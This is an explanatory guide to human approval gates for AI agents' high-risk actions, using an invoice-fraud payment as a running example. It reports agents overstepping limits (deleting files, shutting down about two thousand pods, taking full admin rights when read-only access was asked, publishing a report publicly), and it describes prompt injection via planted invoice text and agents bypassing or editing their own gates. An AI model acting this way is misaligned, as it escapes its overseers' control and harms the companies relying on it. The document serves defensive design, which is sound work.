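# Human approval of high-risk AI agent actions: one-time codes, webhooks, passkeys and biometric checks compared

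## What an approval gate has to establish

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as sending an email, deleting a file or paying an invoice. An action here means one tool call with all its arguments, so paying a supplier EUR 100 and paying them EUR 1,000 are different actions. An approval gate holds an action until a person authorises or refuses it. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly, as a mechanism that lets an agent's action proceed only after human approval. The approver is the person entitled to give that approval. The executor is the service that holds the credentials, such as the company's access to its bank, and performs the action once it is approved. The agent should not hold these credentials, because it could then bypass the gate.

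Approval gates of some kind are already common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counts 15 production systems that have one. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform whose coding agents can show the user a proposed command or file change and wait for a yes or no. Whether a yes is good evidence that a particular person approved a particular action depends on how the gate obtained it and what the gate did with it afterwards.

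### A payment to a changed account

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to read incoming invoices and prepare payments. The agent proposes to pay EUR 48,000 to a supplier the company has dealt with before. The payment would go to a new bank account, because a recent message, apparently from the supplier, asked the company to change the details on file. The finance manager must decide whether to approve the payment.

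This is a common fraud. According to The Irish Times' *Businesses lost almost €20m to online fraud over last two years* (2026), the fraudulent emails typically don't ask for money. They claim that a supplier has moved to a new bank, and when the real supplier later sends an invoice, the business pays it into the fraudster's account. The invoice is genuine, with the right amount and supplier's name, and only the account number is wrong. The sum in the example is realistic too. The 83 victims who reported invoice fraud in the UK in September 2025 lost an average of £47,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *National Crime Agency and NatWest Issue Joint Warning Over Invoice Fraud Threat*. Report Fraud's *Criminals steal £101 million through Payment Diversion Fraud* counts 3,657 reports of diverted payments in the 2025/26 financial year, 813 of them invoice fraud. In the United States, IC3,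 the FBI's internet crime centre, puts 2025 losses from the wider category of business email compromise at $3 billion.

Report Fraud recommends contacting the supplier through details already on file before paying. An approval gate can give the finance manager time and a reason to do this, but the manager still has to do it. Even a gate that works perfectly can therefore produce sound evidence that the finance manager approved a payment to a thief. The gate can establish that the approval was real, but not whether the payment was wise.

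### Why a login is not an approval

Suppose the finance manager signed in at nine in the morning and the agent proposes the payment at three. The login is not evidence that the manager approved the payment. NIST's *Glossary*, from the US standards institute's digital identity guidelines, describes a session as starting with an authentication event, after which the user's software presents a session secret to show that its requests belong to that session. The secret links the three o'clock request to the nine o'clock login, but it doesn't show whether the manager or an agent working inside the same session made the request.

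OWASP, a non-profit security foundation, wrote its *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet* largely with banks in mind. It recommends separate credentials for each transaction, because credentials requested only once cover every transaction in the session, including those that malware submits without the user's knowledge. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the vendor ChainIT, describes a product design built on the same rule. The payment system must reject a session credential as authority to pay, whether the session belongs to a program or to a signed-in person. ChainIT has a product to sell, but the rule follows from the fact that a session credential doesn't show that anyone approved a particular payment.

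The underlying distinction is between authentication and authorisation. Authentication establishes who someone is or, more exactly, in NIST's terms, that they control an authenticator (a phone, a code generator, a security key) registered to an account. Authorisation is the decision to allow something. Either can occur without the other. OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* notes that a visitor who has not authenticated may still be authorised to view a public page. *AI Identity* (2026) applies the distinction to agents. An agent can present valid credentials and act outside its mandate a moment later, for instance because text planted in a document has redirected it.

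For an approval gate, "authorisation" covers two decisions. For example, a company decides in advance that its finance manager may approve payments of a certain size, and the manager then decides whether to approve a particular payment. Logging in doesn't settle either decision. OWASP says that logging in and approving a payment should feel different to the user, who may otherwise release money while thinking they are only signing in again.

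### What "a human approved this" asserts

Gervais, in *What proof of human presence must mean*, an article for a biometrics trade site, describes an agent that is about to send a confidential customer file to an outside adviser. The system receives a successful biometric match for an employee and labels the transfer human-approved. The match alone, he observes, doesn't show that the employee was there, that the sample came from a living person at that moment, or that anybody agreed to send this file to this recipient. The same label on the EUR 48,000 payment would bundle together six claims:

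1. The approver is entitled to approve: this is the finance manager, and the finance manager's powers today cover a payment of this kind.
2. The approver was present when the approval happened.
3. A living human responded, as opposed to a program or a recording.
4. That person saw the action: the supplier, the new account number, the amount.
5. That person intended to approve it.
6. The executor used the approval for this payment, unchanged, and used it once.

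An approval gate needs evidence from outside the authenticator that the approver is entitled to approve the action. A phone or a security key can help to show that the finance manager responded, but the limits on the manager's powers are in the company's own records, which change. Blackburn and colleagues give the case of a finance director whose delegation the company has since amended. The director's credential still works after the power to approve has gone, so the gate has to look up the approver's powers at the time of the approval rather than rely on what was true at enrolment.

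WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, treats a touch on the authenticator as user presence, but a touch does not establish that a living person made it. A liveness check tests for a living person but does not establish who that person is. *A-Tag* (2026) describes a design that checks that a live human is at the device and then signs a fingerprint of a file, deliberately without identifying anyone. That suits a purpose such as marking a document as the work of a person. Used alone on the EUR 48,000 payment, it would let any passer-by release the money.

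It is harder to show that the approver saw the action than that their device responded. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) note that a passkey authenticator signs the data it receives but doesn't display it, so the user sees whatever the web page shows. They conclude that an outsider can verify that the approver's authenticator signed a given action, but can infer that the approver saw it only if the page displayed it accurately. The problem is older than AI agents. Blackburn and colleagues mention payments that two people approve on a screen that doesn't match the file the company eventually sends.

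The literature overclaims most about intent. The FIDO Alliance's *Transaction Confirmation White Paper* (2020), from the industry body behind passkeys, rightly distinguishes being involved in a transaction from intending it, but then says that sending the user the details and collecting a response can confirm intent. In TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, a product manager at Yubico, which makes hardware security keys, goes further and presents touching a key as cryptographic proof of human intent. A touch shows that someone handled the key. Whether the resulting signature covers a particular payment depends on what the gate asked the key to sign, and whether the person knew they were approving that payment depends on what the screen showed them.

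*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues, by contrast, that intent is a state of mind that nobody can observe and a system can only estimate, so it is a mistake to call it "verified". That is hard to dispute, but a gate can still establish that a person made a deliberate gesture in response to stated terms. Gervais claims no more than this, writing that no process can prove understanding, freedom from coercion or good judgement. The gesture must also express approval of the action itself, because what NIST calls authentication intent is only the intent to authenticate. A finance manager who taps a button to confirm their identity, for example, has not agreed to a payment.

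The claim about use concerns what happens after the person approves an action. Even if the other five claims are true, money can go to the wrong account if the account number can change between approval and payment, or be paid twice if one approval can release two payments. Binding means that an approval is valid for only one exact action. OWASP asks for a final check, tied to execution, that the user authorised the transaction. Gervais suggests that any product team can test binding by obtaining a valid approval, changing the destination and seeing whether the system refuses the payment.

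He also warns about the less obvious error of describing an action as human-approved when it went ahead under an earlier delegation. Suppose the finance manager had agreed in March that the agent may pay this supplier's invoices up to EUR 50,000. A payment in October under that agreement might be legitimate, but the finance manager would not have looked at it in October, and the record should show that.

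### The security tools involved

The simplest standard tool for supporting these claims is a shared secret, a value that both the approver's device and the verifier know. The device computes a code from the secret, and the verifier repeats the computation and compares the results. Anyone who can check the code can therefore also produce it. A matching code can show that the right device responded, but it is poor evidence in a later dispute between the finance manager and the company that runs the gate. NIST makes this point about message authentication codes, which are made and checked with the same key. They protect data against alteration but don't provide non-repudiation, which is protection against someone falsely denying a transaction.

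A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. Finding an input that gives a chosen output, or two inputs that give the same output, should be infeasible. The gate can create an action digest by writing out the supplier, account number, amount, currency and every other argument in a fixed format and hashing the result. Changing one digit of the account number changes the digest. The format must be fixed because the same payment with its fields in another order would hash differently. The digest is for machines to compare, and a finance manager who saw only the digest couldn't tell where the money was going.

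A public-key signature uses a private key, which its owner keeps secret and uses to sign, and a related public key, which anyone can use to check signatures but not to make them. When the approver's device signs data that includes the action digest, the approval applies only to that action, and an auditor can verify it years later without any secret. A signature alone does not prevent replay, because a copy of it is still valid. The gate must therefore include a nonce, a value it never repeats, in the signed data and refuse any approval it has already used.

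An authentication factor is one of three kinds of evidence about a person: something they know, such as a PIN; something they have, such as a security key; or something they are, such as a fingerprint. Kodathala and colleagues argue that counting factors, as security advice tends to do, can mislead for agents, because a second factor is valuable only if compromising the first doesn't yield it. By their criterion, an approval protects an action only if it meets two conditions: someone who has compromised the agent still can't produce the approval, and the approval commits to exactly the action that runs. A code generator whose secret is stored on the agent's own computer counts as something the approver has, but it fails the first condition. They assume an honest user with a trusted device, so a company still has to establish who that user is and what that user may approve.

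### Four methods of different kinds

With a one-time code, an app computes a short number from a shared secret and the current time, and the approver enters that number to approve the action. With a webhook, an approval service or chat application sends a message to the gate's web address to report whether someone pressed "approve" or "refuse". With a passkey or hardware security key, the approver's device uses a private key to sign a fresh challenge from the gate, usually after a touch, a PIN or a fingerprint. With a biometric check, a system compares a new sample of the approver's face or finger with an enrolled one. A related technique, proof of personhood, shows that a credential belongs to a unique human without necessarily showing which one.

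These methods serve different purposes, so ranking them from weakest to strongest is misleading. A webhook carries a decision from one system to another. A one-time code, a passkey or a biometric match against an enrolled person authenticates someone. Proof of personhood shows that a credential belongs to a unique human. A single gate may well combine them, for example by using a webhook to deliver an approval signed with a passkey.

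Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers on its platform, shows how to carry a decision without checking who made it. Its sample workflow pauses an expense claim for up to seven days and resumes when an approval arrives. The approval function records whatever approver name the application passes to it, and the button in the sample interface always passes "admin". That is reasonable in a demonstration of how to pause and resume, but a company that copied it for the EUR 48,000 payment would log every approval under "admin" until it added a way to identify who pressed the button. Proof of personhood would not be enough, because it shows only that the approver is a unique human, and so is the fraudster who sent the new account number.

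## Deciding which actions wait for a person

An approval gate can allow a proposed action, refuse it, or hold it and ask a person. The company running the gate has to decide in advance which kinds of action get which response. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), lists asking a person about every action as a common mistake, because tired reviewers end up approving whatever appears.

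### Sorting actions into allow, ask and refuse

The gate can run each action through the following checks in order and stop at the first one that applies:

1. Refuse the action if it is on a list of things the agent may never do, such as switching off the gate's logging.
2. Ask if the action would push a running total, such as the day's payments, over its limit.
3. Allow the action if a standing grant covers it. A standing grant is an approval that a person gave earlier for later similar actions within stated limits.
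4. Ask if the action meets a risk trigger: it is irreversible, it is large, it has a first-time recipient, it changes someone's privileges, or it sends data out of the organisation.
5. Allow the action if the company has listed it as harmless, such as looking up an invoice.
6. Ask about anything else.

The refusals come first so that no approval can override them. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built this priority into ConLeash, a program that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. If a user forbids sending files from outside a project folder to external recipients, ConLeash blocks such an email even when the user has already given the agent broad permission to send email. The final step covers actions nobody anticipated, such as those that become possible when someone connects the agent to a new tool.

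Fixed rules in ordinary code should decide which actions wait for a person. AWS warns against relying on a language model that has read the same material as the agent, because text hidden in an invoice could lead the model to rate the payment as low-risk. The gate can use a model's rating as an extra input if the fixed rules can override it.

Irreversibility is probably the most important reason to require approval, because nobody can repair a wrong decision afterwards. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents damaging, deleting or leaking files. Of the reports that showed whether the user could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss. Reading can be irreversible too, because nobody can make a leaked password secret again. AWS suggests letting read-only actions proceed without approval, which is reasonable for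 invoices but not for credentials.

The amount trigger compares the size of an action with a threshold. The size of a payment is a sum of money, but for other actions it can be a number of files, customers or machines. Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a session in which the company's coding agent tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs.

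To detect a first-time recipient, the gate should compare account numbers rather than names. In the EUR 48,000 example, only the account is new, so a gate that compared names would miss it. The agent also must not be able to edit the list of known accounts. Otherwise, it could save the new account number in the supplier's record, a change that looks harmless, and then pay a "known" account. If the agent must be able to edit supplier records, changes to bank details should also wait for a person.

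A change of privilege is any action that widens what the agent or another account may do. In another of Anthropic's examples, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, but it chose a role with full administrative control. Data can leave the organisation by email, upload or public link, so the gate has to check the destination as well as the tool. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Anthropic's agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site.

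### Counting small actions together

If payments under EUR 1,000 need no approval, an agent can make twenty payments of EUR 900 and spend EUR 18,000 without anyone seeing a request. A cumulative limit prevents this. The gate keeps a running total and requires a person's approval when the next action would take the total over the limit.

It makes sense to keep a running total for each recipient and another for the whole company, because the recipient totals would catch twenty payments to one account but miss twenty payments to twenty accounts. If a daily limit resets at midnight, twice the intended sum can go out within a few minutes around that time. A limit on the previous 24 hours prevents this. The gate should add each payment to the totals as soon as it allows the payment, and subtract any that fail. If it waited for the bank's confirmation, several payments in progress could each appear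 to fit under the same limit.

Some harmful combinations of actions, unlike a series of payments, can't be caught by adding up amounts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted and the recipient is approved, so the email is forbidden only because of where the report's contents came from.

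To catch this, the gate needs a record of what the agent read before it wrote each file. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that treats a new file as containing everything the agent used to make it. The monitor caught 69 of 80 violations of this kind in scripted tests, but only 16 when the researchers removed its memory of earlier steps. It caught 51 when they gave it an incomplete record of the agent's activity, so a company can't rely on such a monitor unless all of the agent's tools report what they do.

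### Approving an action, a plan or a standing grant

A person can approve each action separately, approve a plan containing several actions, or give standing permission. Separate approval takes the most time but gives the clearest evidence of what the person approved, because each answer applies to a single action, such as one payment of a specific amount to a specific account.

People seem to engage more with plans than with individual permission requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of its permission requests. The two rates aren't quite comparable, since a user may reject a plan because it is a poor way to do the job rather than because it is dangerous. But a plan lets people see how the steps fit together, which is hard to judge from one command.

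Approving a plan is difficult because the plan usually comes before the details. An agent that proposes to "pay this week's invoices" may not have read them yet, so the approver can't know the amounts or the accounts. The agent may also do more than the plan suggested. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that one practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed other projects too. A gate should therefore treat an approved plan as temporary permission to act within limits the gate can enforce, and require new approval for any action outside them.

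An agent can also prepare changes for a person to review as a batch before they take effect. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem where the agent edits and deletes freely, but the real files stay as they were until the user accepts the changes. A company could approve a day's payments this way, although a bad payment is easier to overlook in a list of thirty. Batch review doesn't work when the agent needs an action's result before it can continue.

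A standing grant saves the most time and carries the most risk, because the approver agrees to actions that don't exist yet. For payments, it should fix at least four things:

- the tool, so that permission to pay invoices doesn't also permit refunds or payroll
- the recipient, down to the account number
- an expiry date
- a total, usually with a limit on each payment as well

For example, a finance manager might allow the agent to pay one supplier at one account, up to EUR 5,000 per payment and EUR 15,000 in total, until 31 December. The grant can leave open the exact amount within these limits, the invoice number, the payment date and the reference text, because these details change with every invoice and changing them can't redirect the money or increase the possible loss.

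The finance manager's March agreement would be dangerous because it names the supplier but not the account. The EUR 48,000 payment to the thief is under the agreement's EUR 50,000 limit, so it would go through without a prompt. AWS adds that companies should be able to audit and revoke grants, that the riskiest actions should be ineligible for grants or need periodic reconfirmation, and that nobody should issue a grant covering all future operations of one type.

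Software often encourages this last kind of grant. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who clicks "Always Allow" so that an agent can search a sales folder for prices. The permission covers every use of the search tool, so the agent can later search the user's entire home directory. ConLeash offers permission for one file or for the surrounding folder, and asks again when the agent goes further. In recordings of 50 real agent sessions, it detected 278 of the 291 times an agent crossed such a boundary. In a user study, 16 people gave lasting permissions 3.5 times as often when they could limit them this way.

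Very broad rules that people write in advance don't work well either. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. One group decided on each action separately. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

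The people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. They blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% in the group that reviewed each action separately. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules, people had approved 133 when the agent asked. The stakes weren't real, and Yan can't say why the group with rules approved more, but the result suggests that "ask" shouldn't be counted as protection in itself. Yan suggests narrower rules based on the recipient or the amount, which people may find easier to commit to.

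Yan also suggests that the software could detect repeated approvals and propose a rule for the user to confirm. The confirmation is essential because a long run of approvals may be weak evidence of what the user wants. Salerno and colleagues found that people click through familiar requests out of habit or because they are in a hurry.

### What happens to people who approve all day

The 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected cover 13 coding tools between February 2024 and March 2026. The researchers labelled 100 by hand, had an agent label the full set, and reviewed its labels. User review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of them the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31 the approval request contained too little information; some reports fell into both groups. One request showed only a command to run a setup script, not the harmful code inside it.

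Accident rates can't be calculated from these figures because nobody knows how many uneventful sessions went unreported. The people in the 80 cases saw no requests, so those cases don't show people approving bad ones. Zhong and colleagues say people switch requests off because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of them in a session. According to Anthropic's figures, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, which suggests that switching requests off is common.

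Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners about their habits in 18 interviews and a survey published in October 2026. Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and the researchers suspect that the last figure is too low.

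The survey is more useful as a guide to what people think deserves their attention. About three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Majorities said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data or full administrative control of a machine. These answers fit the triggers above quite well, and the things most people would never allow are good candidates for the refusal list.

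Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless, as the company acknowledges. So it ran an experiment through a research vendor with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

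Anthropic was promoting an alternative to manual approval, and the testers had no code of their own to protect. People also did much better in other studies. Yan's participants blocked 60% of unwanted actions when they saw every action. In Hossain and colleagues' study, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions, and those who saw an ordinary approval request refused 45% of the unsafe actions. One likely reason is that unsafe actions were more common in these studies. They made up half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study and seven of the 18 in Yan's, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a long series of ordinary ones. The tasks and participants also differed, so this is only a plausible explanation, but an approver's situation in a real company is much closer to that of Anthropic's testers.

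Asking a reviewer to approve more actions can make a system less safe if the reviewer's attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) illustrates this with a simulation. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less likely to catch one with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw 64% of actions. Turan chose the rate of decline rather than measuring it, so the simulation doesn't show how many requests a company's finance manager can handle.

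### Letting a model review the actions

Companies can also have a second AI model review the agent's actions. Claude Code used to request approval for every file change and shell command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, this meant users couldn't start a large task and walk away. In August 2026 the company made automatic review the default on most of its plans for individuals and teams, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. A classifier now checks each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to requesting the user's approval.

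Anthropic's main reason is safety. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and the rate didn't fall as sessions went on. The company also says that users had already weakened manual approval. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands, and many of these rules allowed anything written in Python or another programming language, which is almost the same as allowing everything. Speed is another reason. Vorwerck (2026) argues in *Running auto mode in production*, a post on the company's site, that a person who reviews every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

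The evidence for the classifier is good but comes mostly from Anthropic, which sells it. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. But users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Even after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of the cases designed to defeat it in tests by Apollo Research, an outside AI safety group.

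Automatic review also takes control away from users. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents. It found that the commercial products often make users choose between answering frequent requests and relying on a model whose decisions they can barely see or adjust.

A classifier could easily misjudge the EUR 48,000 payment, because it checks whether an action fits what the user wants, and the company does want to pay this supplier's genuine invoice. A simple rule about new account numbers is more dependable here. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. A sensible arrangement is to have a model check actions that would otherwise run unreviewed, and to keep sending actions that meet a trigger to a person.

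Sending the right actions for approval doesn't help if the person then approves the unwanted ones. In a third group in Yan's study, a model decided which actions needed approval. It correctly sent all seven unwanted actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

### What an exemption costs

People may review approval requests more carefully if they receive fewer of them, but nobody reviews the exempted actions. Even a tired approver who catches only 5% of dangerous actions catches more than one who never receives them. An exemption also lets through the same kinds of dangerous action every time, so an attacker who learns the rule can choose actions that it exempts.

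Suppose a company's agent proposes 400 actions a day and two approvers share the requests equally. Of these actions, 260 are lookups of ordinary records and 90 are internal changes that are easy to undo. Another 30 are routine payments and messages to known recipients, 16 are unusual in some way, such as a payment to a new account, and 4 are on the refusal list. The table compares three policies: asking for approval of every action, using the sorting procedure without standing grants, and using it with standing grants for the 30 routine payments and messages.

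The time each request takes depends on how much the approver reads. Yan's participants spent about 8 seconds on each action. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the median decision took 33 seconds when people saw the relevant history organised for them.

| Policy | Requests per approver | Minutes per approver at 8 seconds each | Minutes per approver at 33 seconds each | Actions that run unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
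| Ask about everything | 200 | 27 | 110 | 0 |
| Sort, without standing grants | 23 | 3 | 13 | 350 |
| Sort, with standing grants | 8 | 1 | 4 | 380 |

The zero in the first row is misleading because three quarters of each approver's requests would come after the fiftieth, and in that range Anthropic's testers caught about 5% of dangerous commands. The EUR 48,000 payment would be one of 200 requests that day. Under either of the other policies, the payment would still reach an approver, who would have time to call the supplier.

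The standing grants save each approver 15 requests a day, or about eight minutes of careful reading, but nobody sees the 30 routine payments and messages before they go out. If a known supplier sends the same EUR 900 invoice twice, an approver might notice the duplicate under the second policy but won't get the chance under the third. Whether this is worthwhile depends mainly on the limits in the grants, because they cap what the company can lose.

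The company could still check a random sample of the exempt actions the next day. Checking 20 a day would take about 11 minutes. A single bad action among the 380 would have a 5% chance of appearing in the sample, but if the same kind of error happened once every day, the chance of finding it within 30 days would be about 80%. Sampling can therefore find small errors that recur, but an action that could do serious damage the first time has to wait for a person. The company can also test its approvers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to see whether people catch them, and watching whether they disagree with the agent less often over time.

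## Building the pause: holding, approving and executing one exact action

Once a rule sends an action to a person, the gate must block the action until the person answers, and the executor must then run exactly what the person approved. Most of this is record-keeping. The gate stores each proposed action as a request with a state, and allows only certain changes of state.

### The life of a request

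| State | Meaning | What can come next |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent has submitted an action and the gate is applying its rules | Held, unless a rule allows or refuses the action outright |
| Held | The gate has stored the action and is waiting for the approver | Approved, refused, expired or withdrawn |
| Approved | The approver has said yes, but the executor hasn't started | Executing, expired or withdrawn |
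| Executing | The executor has claimed the request and may have contacted the bank | Executed, failed or unknown |
| Unknown | The executor lost track before it learned the result | Executed or failed, once someone has checked |

Refused, expired, withdrawn, executed and failed are final states. If the finance manager finds last week's notification and presses "approve", nothing happens, because that request has expired. To make the payment, the agent has to submit a new request.

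The manager may press "approve" just as the request expires, or two copies of the executor may pick up the same approved payment. The gate therefore has to check the request's state and change it in a single atomic database operation, meaning that nothing else can change the state between the check and the update. If one copy of the executor moves the request from approved to executing, the other copy can no longer claim it.

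If software checks a request before claiming it, the request can change in between. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design record in the documentation of an open-source content management system, describes this fault in software where people approve an agent's tool calls. The software compared the stored request with what the person had reviewed, and only then claimed the request. A second approval screen made no comparison, so people could approve actions it had never displayed.

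In the third fault described in the same record, the software logged a warning and carried on when it failed to save an approval, so a destructive tool call could run with no record of who had approved it. A gate should save the approval before the executor starts, and block the action if the save fails.

### Keeping the gate out of the agent's reach

The easiest gate to build is a function in the agent's own program that runs before each tool call. This gate runs in the same process (the same running program and memory) as the agent it is supposed to restrain. An agent that can run code or edit files might change the function or the list of approved requests. It could do this by accident, for example by removing a check it mistook for the cause of an error.

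Splitting the work between separate services is safer. The agent's credential lets it only submit requests and read their status. The gate stores the requests, and approvers respond through an interface that the agent's credential can't open. The executor holds the bank credential and takes its work only from the gate's store. It ignores anything the agent sends it about approval, including a field in the tool call that marks the request as approved by the manager.

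*Faramesh* (2026) proposes a control system for agents that makes this separation its first guarantee. Every operation with an outside effect passes through one boundary, and if the boundary fails, the action is blocked. The guarantee depends on how a company deploys the system. If someone leaves a copy of the bank credential in a file the agent can read, the agent can bypass the boundary, however well the boundary's code works.

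Microsoft points out that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, has no built-in step that checks a call against a policy before it runs. Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit adds that step by intercepting tool calls. PolicyLayer, a vendor that favours checking calls on their way between the agent and the tool, objects that developers have to build the toolkit into each agent's code, and that its rate limits run inside the agent's process. The objection is fair, but an agent can also bypass a checkpoint on the network if it holds a credential and can reach the bank by another route. Where the credential is stored therefore matters more than which product intercepts the calls.

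### Binding the approval to one payment

Suppose the finance manager rings the supplier, learns that it hasn't changed banks, and refuses the EUR 48,000 payment to the new account. The agent then proposes to pay the same invoice to the account on file. This is a different action, and it is large enough to need its own approval.

The gate first replaces every reference in the action with the value it stands for. If the action contained only "supplier 117" and the executor looked up the account when it paid, someone could edit the supplier's record after the approval and redirect the money without changing the action. For the same reason, approval to run a script has to cover its contents as well as its name.

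The gate then writes the action in a fixed format. JSON, the text format that most tools use for arguments, allows fields in any order and extra spaces almost anywhere. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme, published as RFC 8785, removes this freedom. It sorts the field names, drops the optional spaces and prescribes one way to write each number and special character. The payment to the account on file becomes a single line (the account numbers here are standard specimens):

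```
{"arguments":{"amount":"48000.00","currency":"EUR","invoice":"INV-2207","payee":"Example Supplies","payee_account":"IE29AIBK93115212345678"},"tool":"pay_invoice"}
```

The payment that the manager refused differs only in the account number:

```
{"arguments":{"amount":"48000.00","currency":"EUR","invoice":"INV-2207","payee":"Example Supplies","payee_account":"DE89370400440532013000"},"tool":"pay_invoice"}
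```

The gate computes the action digest by running the line through SHA-256, a standard hash function that produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing even one character flips about half of the bits on average, so the two lines have unrelated digests. An approval that contains the first digest is therefore invalid for the second payment.

RFC 8785 standardises how an action is written, but two texts with the same meaning can still differ. The amount above is text because the scheme treats numbers as floating-point values, which can't represent every long number exactly. As text, "48000" and "48000.00" give different digests, so the gate should fix the number of decimal places before hashing. If it doesn't, the worst result is a needless second request. It is more dangerous to leave out of the line anything that affects the payment, because that detail can then change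 without changing the digest. Mindburn's note on approval systems gives an easily overlooked example, an update that changes how a tool interprets the same arguments. Adding the tool's version to the line deals with that.

The digest identifies the payment, but the company may legitimately make the same payment twice, and one approval shouldn't cover both. So the gate adds a unique request identifier and an expiry time. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual proposal to the body that publishes internet standards, also aims to make each approval cover one exact action and work only once. Its sample record expires after 15 minutes and contains the action's hash, a nonce, the agent that made the request, the named approver, and the identifier and hash of the policy that required approval. With a passkey, the approver's device can sign a record like this. With the other methods, the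 company has to trust the gate to keep the approver's answer and the record together.

Keeping the request identifier out of the action digest helps the gate detect duplicate requests. If an agent mistakenly submits the same invoice twice, the two requests have different identifiers but the same digest, so the gate can alert the approver.

The hash can also cover what the approver was told. Bernstein, software for running agents, creates an approval card that contains the digest of the arguments, the agent's stated reason, an estimate of the damage the action could do, instructions for undoing it and a deadline. It hashes the whole card, so an investigator can later establish what the approver was told. The same code should compute the digest for the approval screen and for the final check. TYPO3 moved to a single shared definition because two separate ones can become inconsistent over time,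 and the check then compares different things.

After the approval, the executor should run the stored action without involving the agent again. Some designs instead have the agent resubmit the call once it has permission, which gives a language model another chance to alter the arguments. Immediately before paying, the executor should still recompute the digest from the stored copy, since a software fault or a database edit could have changed it. It should also check that the manager is still allowed to approve this amount and that the payment still fits within the day's limits, because other payments may have gone out while this one was waiting.

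### How current frameworks hold an action

LangGraph, a framework for building agents, has an interrupt function that pauses a run and saves its state. When an answer arrives, LangGraph runs the paused step again from the beginning, so any payment made earlier in that step would happen twice. If the step asks the model what to do, the model may propose a different action the second time, and the approval given for the first action would apply to the new one. A developer avoids both problems by saving the proposed action in one step, pausing in a second, and paying in a third.

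In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a developer marks a tool as needing approval. When the model calls that tool, the run stops and hands the pending call to the application, which approves or rejects it and resumes from a saved state. The application can store that state indefinitely, but the state contains the arguments awaiting approval, so the agent must not be able to edit it. Neither framework establishes who approved or rejected the call, so the application has to do so.

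Cloudflare offers two kinds of pause. In its Workflows product, an expense approval identifies a paused workflow, which then processes the expense it has held since the start. This is the right pattern, and the workflow can wait for months without keeping an agent running. Cloudflare's Code Mode is for agents that write programs to call their tools. When a program reaches a tool that needs approval, Cloudflare stores the tool's name and arguments and stops the program. After approval, it runs the same program again, using logged results for completed calls instead of repeating them, and makes the approved call. A builder should test what happens if the program produces different arguments on the second run, for instance because it reads the clock.

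AWS recommends its Step Functions service when the approver is someone other than the agent's user. The workflow issues a token and pauses. An approval application receives the token, shows the request to the approver and returns the token with a success or failure message. The application holds the credentials for calling Step Functions, so the approver never calls it directly. The token identifies the paused workflow but contains nothing about the payment. Binding the approval to the payment therefore depends on the workflow using its own stored payment details. If the workflow took the account number from the application's reply, whoever controlled that reply could choose the account.

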